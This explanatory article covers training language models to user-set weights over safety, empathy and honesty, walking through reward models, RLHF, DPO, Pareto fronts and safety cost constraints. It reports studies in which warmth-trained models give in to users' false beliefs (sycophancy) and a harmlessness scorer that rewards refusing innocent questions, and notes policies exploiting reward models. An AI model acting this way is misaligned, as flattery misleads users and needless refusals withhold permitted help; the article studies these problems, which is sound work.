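# Aligning language models to user-set weights over safety, empathy, honesty and other rewards

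## What it means to train a model to a user's weights

Multi-objective alignment means training or steering a language model toward several goals at once when those goals can conflict. Developers score the model's responses on attributes called objectives, such as safety, empathy and honesty. A list of numbers, called the weight vector, sets how much each objective counts. If a user sets the weights to 50% safety, 30% empathy and 20% honesty, the model should write responses that score well under that weighting, and it should adjust them when the weights change.

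In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, for example, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two objectives, harmlessness and helpfulness, and asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, elk, bear and others. With an even split, it gave a similar list and added a reminder to check local laws and hold the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

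Ordinary training doesn't let users set these weights. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, describe it as committing to a single average preference that the developer picks. The developer has already settled the trade-off between rewards. For example, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, put helpfulness first during training when a request was potentially harmful. For the final evaluation, they asked their labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

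### From human comparisons to a reward

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its training data are preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. The usual link between the numbers and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

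Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the first response's reward is 1 point higher, its chance rises to about 73%, and if it is 2 points higher, to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

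Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. They also trained reward models on data from four fifths of the labellers and tested them on the rest. These models predicted the held-out labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, close to the 72.6% rate at which the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other. A reward is an estimate of what a particular group of people would prefer, and members of that group often disagree.

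The formula uses only differences in reward, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that human-written answers averaged zero. The range of scores also varies between reward models trained under different settings, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) notes. These ranges matter when several rewards are combined. If empathy scores run from 0 to 10 and safety scores from 0 to 1, the empathy score will determine most decisions even when the weights are equal.

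Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model against the reward model. Researchers call the language model a policy, written π, because they treat it as a probability distribution over responses. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximize is

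$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over a set of prompts D. The second is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model, π_ref. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

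*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to penalize a policy for drifting from its starting model. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, so without the penalty the policy may find odd text that scores well but reads badly. The penalty also preserves variety, since training without it can collapse onto one high-scoring answer. The right strength depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports a β of 0.05 for most runs and 0.0325 with larger, 70-billion-parameter reward models, reasoning that a better reward model is harder to exploit. Lee and colleagues used 0.2. These values are not directly comparable because reward ranges differ.

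### DPO and adapters

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that maximizes the objective above is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Turned around, this gives the reward in terms of the policy: r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Z is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response, but it depends only on the prompt and so cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. What remains is a loss that needs only preference pairs, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other:

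$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with the largest changes for pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method matched or beat PPO-based training on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as its advantages.

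Adapters address a different problem, the storage needed to keep many versions of a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original model and learns only a correction to each chosen matrix of parameters. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared inner dimension is its rank. For a square matrix 12,288 numbers wide, full training changes about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 correction has 98,304. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a saved version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred versions and one copy of the original model would take about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. A server can switch versions by replacing one adapter with another.

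For some years it was unclear whether such a small correction lowers quality. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that in reinforcement learning adapters matched full training even at rank 1, though they fell behind in supervised training once the dataset outgrew the adapter's capacity. The reinforcement learning tests used mathematics problems with a right answer, not rewards for empathy or honesty, but the paper's explanation is general. It estimates that a scored response carries only about one bit of information, and even a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters to store it in.

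### The weighted sum

With several reward models, a weight vector w = (w₁, …, w_K) holds one number per objective. None is negative and together they sum to 1. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, give the standard way of using it, the weighted sum or linear scalarization:

$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

This single score takes the place of r in the RLHF objective, and everything else stays as it was.

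Suppose a user writes that they have lost their job, feel worthless, and want to know whether things will get better. Reply A gives a crisis line and says that nobody can promise an outcome, but its tone is impersonal. Reply B is warm and promises that all will be well. Reply C is fairly warm, mentions help and makes no promises. Three invented reward models score the replies from 0 to 1 as follows.

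| Reply | Safety | Empathy | Honesty | Sum at equal weights | Sum at (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | Sum at (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.667 | 0.410 | **0.810** |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.633 | **0.820** | 0.570 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | **0.700** | 0.665 | 0.725 |

Reply B's weighted sum under the empathy-heavy weights is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.82. C has the highest sum under equal weights, B under the empathy-heavy weights, and A under the weights that favour safety and honesty. At 50% safety, 30% empathy and 20% honesty, C scores 0.71 and A scores 0.70, so a small error in any one reward model would reverse their order.

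Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, warn that outcomes may not change in proportion to the weights, so anyone who sets weights in advance is making an educated guess about the result. In the example, if safety and honesty evenly split the weight that empathy leaves, C wins as long as empathy has between about 26% and 47%. Raising empathy from 45% to 50% switches the winner to B, and B still wins at 80%.

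Because of the KL penalty, a trained policy still writes lower-scoring responses some of the time. If the starting model writes A, B and C equally often, then under the formula for the best policy, a model trained on the empathy-heavy weights would write B about 96% of the time when β is 0.05, 63% when β is 0.2, and 40% when β is 1. A user's weights can therefore have a strong effect or hardly any, depending on the β that the developer sets.

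### The Pareto front and hypervolume

One response dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. None of the three replies dominates another. A fourth reply at (0.70, 0.60, 0.65) would score lower than C on all three objectives, so it would not rank first under any weight vector. The Pareto front is the set of options that nothing dominates, so improving on one objective means doing worse on another. When researchers compare models instead of replies, each point is a model's average scores over many prompts at one setting of the weights. Maximizing a weighted sum with every weight above zero always selects a point on the front, but some points on a front may not maximize the sum under any weights.

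To compare whole fronts, researchers commonly use hypervolume. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define it as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, out to a fixed reference point. With two objectives it is an area. Take a model that, at three settings, averages (0.90, 0.30), (0.60, 0.90) and (0.75, 0.65) on safety and empathy, and put the reference point at (0, 0). Each setting covers the rectangle between the origin and itself, and the overlaps count once. Reading from left to right, the area is

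0.60 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.6825.

Without the middle setting it would be 0.63. More good trade-offs, or better ones, mean a larger area.

The hypervolume depends on the reference point. Moving that point to (0.5, 0.2) reduces the area to 0.1525. The middle setting still adds 0.0525, but this is now a third of the total instead of a thirteenth. Lee and colleagues put their reference point a little below the worst score of any method in their comparison, which is sensible but means their hypervolumes can't be compared with anyone else's. Hypervolume also doesn't depend on which weights produced which point. A model that treated every request for safety as a request for empathy, and vice versa, could still have an excellent hypervolume. Measuring steerability, or how far and how reliably scores move in the requested direction, therefore requires other metrics as well.

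### Priorities, targets and minimums

"50% safety" sets how much a point of safety is worth relative to a point of something else. It does not mean a safety score of 0.5, or that half of the responses will be safe. A user who chose that weight might well have meant something different.

One alternative is a target score, such as "empathy of about 0.65". Lee and colleagues point out that putting target scores in the prompt requires knowing the range of each reward beforehand, and a user is unlikely to know whether 1.7 is a high score for empathy. Targets can also be unattainable, as (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) is in the example. Sometimes the same numbers are both a priority and a target. He and colleagues penalize their model when its average rewards are too far from the weight vector, so (0.5, 0.5) serves as both. They therefore stress that a higher reward is not always a better result, which is true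 of a target but odd for a priority.

A user may instead want as much empathy as possible while keeping honesty at 0.6 or above. This minimum rules out B, whose honesty is 0.4, and leaves C as the best option. The weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) favor B because enough empathy can offset any amount of dishonesty in a weighted sum. Raising the weight on honesty would eventually favor C, but scores vary by prompt, so the same weights may still allow low honesty elsewhere. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) sets minimums directly by maximizing one primary objective subject to lower bounds on the others. For safety in particular, a minimum is probably closer to what most people mean.

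### What a steerable model has to beat

The simplest comparison is a single-objective model, which is trained on only one reward. It should be hard to beat on that reward because its training didn't have to balance any others. A steerable model should come close to it when all the weight is on that reward, and should earn a higher weighted sum when the weights are mixed. In the example, a model trained only for safety writes A, which serves the safety-minded user well but gives the empathy-minded user 0.41 when 0.82 was possible.

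The fixed-weight model is the harder baseline to beat. Its developer trains it on one weight vector and has to retrain it to change the vector. In principle, it performs as well as the method allows at that vector, so a steerable model can do little better than match it there. The steerable model has to perform better at other vectors or require less compute. Covering two objectives in steps of 10% takes 11 fixed-weight models, which Lee and colleagues trained in about 102 GPU-hours. Covering three objectives takes 66 models.

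The gain from steering also has to exceed any loss in reply quality. Suppose a fixed-weight model, trained at equal weights, always writes C, while a steerable model picks the right reply for each user but writes it slightly worse, losing 0.1 on every objective. The empathy-minded user does better with the steerable model (0.72 against 0.665). The user who favours safety and honesty does slightly worse (0.71 against 0.725), and the user with equal weights loses the full 0.1. A good compromise already serves many people tolerably, and the case for steering is strongest for users whose weights are far from those used to train the compromise model.

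## Reward models for safety, empathy and honesty, and how far they conflict

Weights apply to reward model scores, so a user who sets honesty to 20% gives that weight to whatever the honesty model measures, which might be a candid tone, a match with a known answer, or agreement with a source document. The choice of weights matters only if the rewards conflict. If the safest reply to every prompt were also the most empathetic and the most honest, all weights would lead to the same reply.

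### Building a scorer

Developers can train a scorer on preference pairs that people have labelled for one attribute. Lee and colleagues took their harmlessness and helpfulness scores from two such GPT-2 models, each trained on a different part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. Reusing an existing classifier takes less work. For humour, Lee and colleagues used a classifier that labels text as humorous or not, and took its raw score for the humorous class. This score favours brief, casual replies over long explanatory ones, so a user who asks for more humour will also tend to get shorter answers.

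Developers can also give a general-purpose language model a written rubric and have it return a score. *ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) relied mostly on rubrics to label a dataset for five "prosocial" attributes: empathy, sensitivity, non-judgement, truthfulness and helpfulness.

Their dataset has about 23,500 prompts. A language model wrote about 3,500 of them as requests with harmful intent, following the categories in OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. The other 20,000 come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of prompts and responses for safety training. Each prompt has two replies. For 10,000 of the PKU prompts, the researchers kept the two replies in the collection. For the other 10,000, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote both replies at different randomness settings. Two other models wrote the replies to the 3,500 model-written prompts. Automatic filters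 then removed unsafe text and near-duplicates.

Three models scored the replies. HelpingAI2-9B, a small model built for emotional conversation, scored empathy and sensitivity. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, scored non-judgement and truthfulness. The PKU team's reward model, beaver-7b-v1.0-reward, scored helpfulness. For each attribute, the researchers labelled the higher-scoring reply as preferred, but left the pair out of training for that attribute if the scores were too close. A single pair can therefore carry labels that disagree, with one reply preferred for empathy and the other for truthfulness. A steerable model has to learn from these disagreements, because when all five labels match, the same reply is preferred at every weight vector.

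The empathy rubric runs from 0 to 1 and includes examples for a user who writes about wanting to end their life. A reply that expresses sorrow and suggests a crisis line gets 0.9, "Sorry to hear that. Try to distract yourself" gets 0.2, and a reply that encourages the user to do it gets 0. The judge looks for a named feeling, a caring tone and a supportive next step in the text, so the score can only roughly indicate whether the user would feel understood.

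The five attributes also overlap more than their names suggest. The rubric for sensitivity defines it as emotional awareness, compassion and kindness, and includes an instruction for the judge to ignore correctness and concentrate on empathy. The same model scores both attributes, so moving weight from empathy to sensitivity probably changes very little. Non-judgement scores may vary too little to be useful. All five worked examples that Banerjee and colleagues print score a perfect 1 for non-judgement, though five chosen examples may not represent the full dataset.

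People took part in the project in other roles, choosing among weight vectors and comparing finished systems. In the comparison, five crowdworkers picked which of three replies best fitted the attributes, and their agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Banerjee and colleagues observe that in tied cases, the choice often depended on whether an annotator put empathy above truthfulness. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how to weight the attributes rather than how to score them, so a better scorer would not remove it.

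The five labels don't include safety, and both replies in every pair have already passed a safety filter. A model can therefore learn from the data which of two safe replies is warmer, but not how to trade safety against warmth. A user who wants to give safety a 50% weight needs a separate safety scorer, or a system that handles safety before applying the weights, as ProSocialAlign does.

### What a truthfulness score measures

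Banerjee and colleagues' truthfulness rubric scores a reply on whether it gives its constraints and reasons plainly, flags uncertainty, corrects false beliefs respectfully, keeps the user's trust even when refusing, and avoids misleading or overconfident claims. The judge sees only the question and the reply, with no reference answer or source to consult. Both sample replies refuse harmful requests, and both score 1. They are honest about what the model won't do, but they contain hardly any factual claims that could be wrong.

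A label of this kind is decent evidence of candour, but it is evidence of accuracy only as far as the judge knows the subject. If a reply gives the wrong dose of a drug in a measured tone, and the judge doesn't know the right dose, the reply can score as well as a correct one. Confident false statements are hardest to catch on obscure subjects, where users most need the score. Banerjee and colleagues' check of general ability fits this reading. Their steered Llama 3 model scored 63.9% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the same as the unsteered model.

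Scorers with reference answers avoid the problem because they don't rely on a judge's opinion. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested models on trivia questions from TriviaQA by checking whether the reply matched the stored answer after standardizing case and punctuation. For medical exam questions from MedQA, they checked whether the model picked the right option. Such scorers can't grade questions that have no stored answer, such as "Will things get better for me?", and they can mark a correct reply wrong if it is worded unexpectedly.

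Two other kinds of honesty scorer compare a reply with its source text or with the model's other answers, rather than with the facts. For summaries, Lee and colleagues used a faithfulness detector that penalizes content the original post doesn't support. It works without outside knowledge, but it doesn't penalize a summary for repeating a false claim from the post. MASK, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues also used, tests whether a model's answers under pressure contradict the ones it gives without pressure. A model can fail this test despite giving the right answer without pressure, or pass it by giving the same wrong answer both times.

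A developer who wants the honesty weight to cover factual accuracy needs reference answers for at least some of the training prompts, because raising the weight with only a rubric mostly makes the model sound more candid.

### Safety as a cost

The PKU team scores helpfulness and harm with separate models. In Safe RLHF, the team's training method, annotators compare two responses, and a reward model R learns from their choices in the usual way. Annotators also mark individual responses as safe or harmful, and a cost model C learns from those marks as well as from comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues give its loss, which in slightly plainer notation is

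$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_h)-C(x,y_s)\big)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s\cdot C(x,y)\big)\big]$$

Here y_h is the more harmful of two responses and y_s the less harmful, while s is +1 for a response marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the ordinary pairwise loss. The second term pushes the cost of harmful responses above zero and that of safe ones below, which makes zero a meaningful threshold. A cost of −2 corresponds to an 88% probability that the response is safe. An ordinary reward model's scores can't be read this way because their zero is arbitrary.

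Safe RLHF needs that zero for its training objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\le 0$$

Training maximizes the policy's helpfulness reward while keeping its average cost at or below −d. A larger d means a wider safety margin. Unlike a weight, this limit doesn't let greater helpfulness make up for a higher average cost. But because the limit applies to the average, a policy could satisfy it and still write an occasional harmful response if its other responses were safe enough to compensate.

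A developer could also use −C as the safety reward in a weighted sum. The zero that separates safe from unsafe responses would then have no effect, because adding a constant to any reward leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, and safety would become a matter of degree. The separate cost model would still be useful, since its labels isolate harm from everything else that makes people prefer a response.

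### Warmth and factual errors

Empathy and honesty could conflict if sounding warm also involves avoiding disagreement with the user. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, April 2026), using five models: Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style with the same meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned the five models on the rewritten replies.

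The effect of fine-tuning on the models' warmth was measured with a score that needs no rubric. GPT-2, an older language model, estimates how likely a text is after an opening such as "My friend said" and after one such as "The stranger said". Text that is relatively more likely after the friendly opening counts as warmer. Human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer than the originals.

Ibrahim and colleagues then asked each model 500 questions from each of TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and disinformation. GPT-4o graded the free-text answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human ones. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. One of them, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, labels truthfulness in ProSocialAlign's data. A judge of this generation clearly has gaps in its knowledge, though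 spotting an error may be easier than avoiding one.

After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that controls for model and task. The average increase relative to the original error rates was about 60%. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of the four task averages.

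The gap between warm and original models changed with what users disclosed. When Ibrahim and colleagues added a sentence expressing sadness to the question, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no significant difference, and deference toward the model narrowed the gap to 5.24 points. Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken view sycophancy. When users stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the gap was 11 points, and it rose to 12.1 when they also expressed emotion.

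Several simpler explanations don't account for the effect. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so they hadn't lost their safety training. They also did about as well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

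In the most informative control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models across all conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. In another control, the researchers used the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) to ask the original versions of these three models to be warm. Accuracy often fell here too. The drop was smaller on average and less consistent than with warm fine-tuning, but it reached 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama when users stated false beliefs.

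Some figures differ in the preprint, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). It includes the cold control for only two models, neither of them GPT-4o. It also describes the effect of sadness as a near doubling, because it compares 11.9 points with a baseline of 6.8. The Nature version uses a baseline of 7.43 and calls the effect a 60% increase.

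### A reply: warmth or fine-tuning?

Shi and colleagues responded to the study in October 2026. They argue that it lacked a control model fine-tuned on the same conversations with no change of tone. Without one, the study can't rule out that any fine-tuning on casual multi-turn chat might make a model worse at single factual questions, whatever the tone of the replies. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions: one with ChatGPT's original replies, one with every reply made warm, and one with the tone adapted to the subject. They trained three models on each version.

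The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA.

| Model | Original replies | All warm | Tone adapted to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 | −5.3 | −8.0 |
| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 | −5.8 |

On average the tone made almost no difference, which supports Shi and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning itself causes much of the damage. But the average depends heavily on DeepSeek-R1. In the other two models, the warm version lost slightly more than the version with the original replies, as Ibrahim and colleagues would predict.

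Neither control isolates tone perfectly. The cold replies in the Nature study are also more concise, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold styles may differ in other ways. Shi and colleagues' neutral replies are unedited ChatGPT text, while their warm replies were rewritten, so the two differ in more than warmth. The tests also differ. Ibrahim and colleagues collected free-text answers, whereas Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, which gives a model less room to soften an answer or give a vague one.

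A further experiment by Shi and colleagues favours their opponents in one respect. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks, to remove the mismatch between chat data and factual questions. Warm fine-tuning then barely affected TruthfulQA scores, which fell by 0, 2 and 0 points across the three models. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts itself under pressure, the warm versions lost 23, 9 and 13 points. Versions trained to be direct with mathematics, firm against flattery, professional about medicine and warm only in emotional support all did better on MASK than the warm versions, with changes of −8, +20 and −6 points.

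The sycophancy test supports few conclusions because the three models had little room to get worse. Before any fine-tuning, they gave non-sycophantic answers only 4% to 6% of the time.

Together, the two studies suggest that warmth need not reduce a model's factual knowledge, but that training for warmth in every context makes the model less likely to maintain correct answers when a user challenges them. Both studies trained models on warm text without a separate reward for honesty, so their results apply to training that gives honesty no weight of its own. Ibrahim and colleagues name multi-objective training, with joint rewards for warmth and accuracy, as a possible remedy, but they didn't test it.

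A prompt alone can also make a model's tone depend on context. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm at all times, its TriviaQA accuracy fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about emotional content and direct about facts, its accuracy was the highest of the eight prompts tested. A single empathy weight applied to every message would not make this distinction unless the reward model itself adds little reward for warmth in answers to trivia questions.

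### Conflicts that come from the scorer

Some conflicts between empathy and honesty arise from careless definitions. A sycophancy test that counts any acknowledgement of the user's feelings as yielding will rate kind models as dishonest. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores acknowledgement and yielding separately. In its example, a user insists that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for it. A good reply keeps to the facts and is kind about the humiliation. Agreeing with the user would fail on sycophancy, and a cold lecture on physics would fail on "calibrated validation", the paper's term for accurately acknowledging what the user has shared.

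The benchmark has 500 scenarios. In each one, a simulated user sends five messages, adapting the pressure to the model's replies, and a judge model scores the conversation from 1 to 4 on each axis. Seven rules cover sycophancy. For instance, a model should keep its position when the user merely insists, but change it when the user brings new evidence. Three more cover validation, and require the model to acknowledge what the user shared, avoid distorting it, and leave personal decisions to the user.

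One reply can satisfy all ten of these rules, so they don't force a trade-off. Pulipaka and colleagues still found one in the eight models they tested. The models tended to give in under sustained pressure, and they tended to become cold when instructed to put accuracy first. These results describe how current models behave and don't show that honest and empathetic replies are hard to write.

Human preference data may be part of the cause. In a study published in Science, chatbots were on average 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's existing point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Participants preferred the sycophantic models even when those models gave bad advice. If annotators share this preference, a reward model trained on their general preferences will reward agreement, and an empathy reward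 trained on the question "which reply feels more supportive?" is especially likely to do so.

Reinforcement learning can then make the problem worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic responses are more common among the starting model's high-reward responses than among its responses overall. The same reasoning applies to any two attributes and gives a general rule for when weights have an effect.

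### Correlation decides what the weights can do

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also holds for a weighted sum, with Σ w_k r_k in place of r. Differentiating the average of one reward with respect to the weight on another gives a simple result:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r_j]}{\partial w_k} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_j, r_k)}{\beta}$$

The covariance is taken over the policy's own responses to a prompt. More weight on empathy lowers average honesty if the covariance between empathy and honesty is negative, meaning that warm replies tend to be less honest, and raises it if warm replies tend to be more honest.

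Since weights sum to 1, raising one means lowering another. Suppose two rewards have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ. Moving a small amount of weight δ from the second to the first changes their averages by

$$\Delta\mathbb{E}[r_1] = \frac{\delta\,\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\beta},\qquad \Delta\mathbb{E}[r_2] = -\,\frac{\delta\,\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\beta}$$

If two rewards have a correlation of 1, the weights have no effect. At 0.9 they have a tenth of the effect they would have on uncorrelated rewards, and at −0.65 they have 1.65 times that effect. The spread of the scores also matters. If a non-judgement scorer gives nearly every reply a 1, the standard deviation of its scores (σ) is close to zero, and no weight on it will change the model much.

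The job-loss example with replies A, B and C shows both strong agreement and strong conflict between rewards. Safety and honesty have a correlation of 0.96 across the three replies. With no weight on empathy, A scores highest however the user divides the weight between the other two. Safety and empathy have a correlation of almost −1, so their relative weights largely determine which reply the user gets.

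Lee and colleagues measured how far real reward models agree. They took responses from a model that hadn't yet been trained on any of the rewards and counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. Unrelated reward models would agree 50% of the time. The rank correlation compares how the two models order all the responses.

| Prompts | Rewards | Agreement | Rank correlation |
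|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (chat) | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails (chat) | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails (chat) | Humour, helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH-RLHF (chat) | Humour, helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Reddit posts | Summary quality, faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| Reddit posts | Summary quality (second scorer), faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

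The harmlessness and helpfulness models disagree on roughly three in four response pairs, so a user's weights often determine which response is preferred. Some of this disagreement comes from scoring errors. Lee and colleagues found that their harmlessness model for HH-RLHF gives high scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, while a second harmlessness model penalizes the same refusals. A user who asked for more safety would get a less useful language model and no extra protection. This error can't explain all the disagreement, because agreement is just as low on BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and refusing is often right.

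Summary quality and faithfulness barely conflict. A short summary that adds nothing to the post can do well on both, and Lee and colleagues found little trade-off between them. For many weight settings, another setting gave summaries that scored better on both. With the second scorer for summary quality, their conditioned model wrote nearly identical summaries at every weight vector. Even the fixed-weight models differed only slightly in their scores.

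The last two rows also show that correlation is a limited guide to how well steering works. Their correlations are almost the same, yet steering still had some effect with the first summary scorer and collapsed with the second. The formula predicts that changing the weights should have a considerable effect when the correlation is near zero. This prediction probably fails because the formula describes small changes from the current policy, while training can go much further. If two rewards are unrelated, training can often find responses that are close to the best on both, which leaves no tradeoff for the weights to adjust. Training can't do this with strongly opposed rewards, because few responses score well on both.

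A developer can run the same check before training anything. ProsocialAlign's five labels cover the same pairs of replies, so the developer can count how often any two labels agree on which reply is better. If they nearly always agree, as empathy and sensitivity might, giving the user a separate weight for each has little effect, and one combined objective would work better. If they often disagree, the weights will change what the model writes, and the developer should read some of the disputed pairs to check that the disagreement comes from the attributes themselves and not from flawed scorers.

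## The weighted sum of rewards

The weighted sum is easy to compute, and it can reach every trade-off on the Pareto front when rewards are averaged over many replies. But an objective with a weight of 20% doesn't always get 20% of the influence on training, and the difference depends on details that users never see.

### One training run per weight vector

Multi-objective RLHF is the most direct use of the weighted sum. The developer runs ordinary RLHF with the weighted sum as the reward, and each weight vector needs a separate run, which produces a model with those weights fixed. Lee and colleagues note that later papers use this as the reference method, even though the number of runs makes it impractical for large models.

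The method needs no new algorithm because the average of the responses' weighted sums equals the weighted sum of their average rewards. A developer can therefore score each response separately and still optimize the average trade-off. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that this property turns a problem with many rewards into a standard single-reward problem, and that non-linear combinations generally don't have it.

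Weights of exactly zero cause a small problem. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two options that score (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). With all the weight on the first objective, the options tie, although the second option is better on the other objective. A user who puts all the weight on empathy and none on honesty may therefore get a model that is less honest but no more empathetic. Setting honesty to 1% breaks the tie.

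### What a weighted sum can reach

Suppose a model can write three replies: a safe one with safety and empathy scores of (1, 0), a warm one with (0, 1) and a balanced one with (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another. If the weight on safety is w and the weight on empathy is 1 − w, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. At least one of w and 1 − w is 0.5 or more, so no weights select the balanced reply.

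The survey describes the same problem for a mining company with three possible sites. Two sites each yield a different mineral, and the third yields some of both, but less in total. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, yet no pair of mineral prices would make it the most profitable.

A balanced reply can have the highest weighted sum only if it scores above the straight line between the two extremes. A reply at (0.6, 0.6) would have the highest sum for any safety weight between 40% and 60%. Reply C in the job-loss example also lies above the line, since it scores (0.75, 0.65, 0.70) on safety, empathy and honesty, while an even mixture of A and B averages (0.75, 0.60, 0.60).

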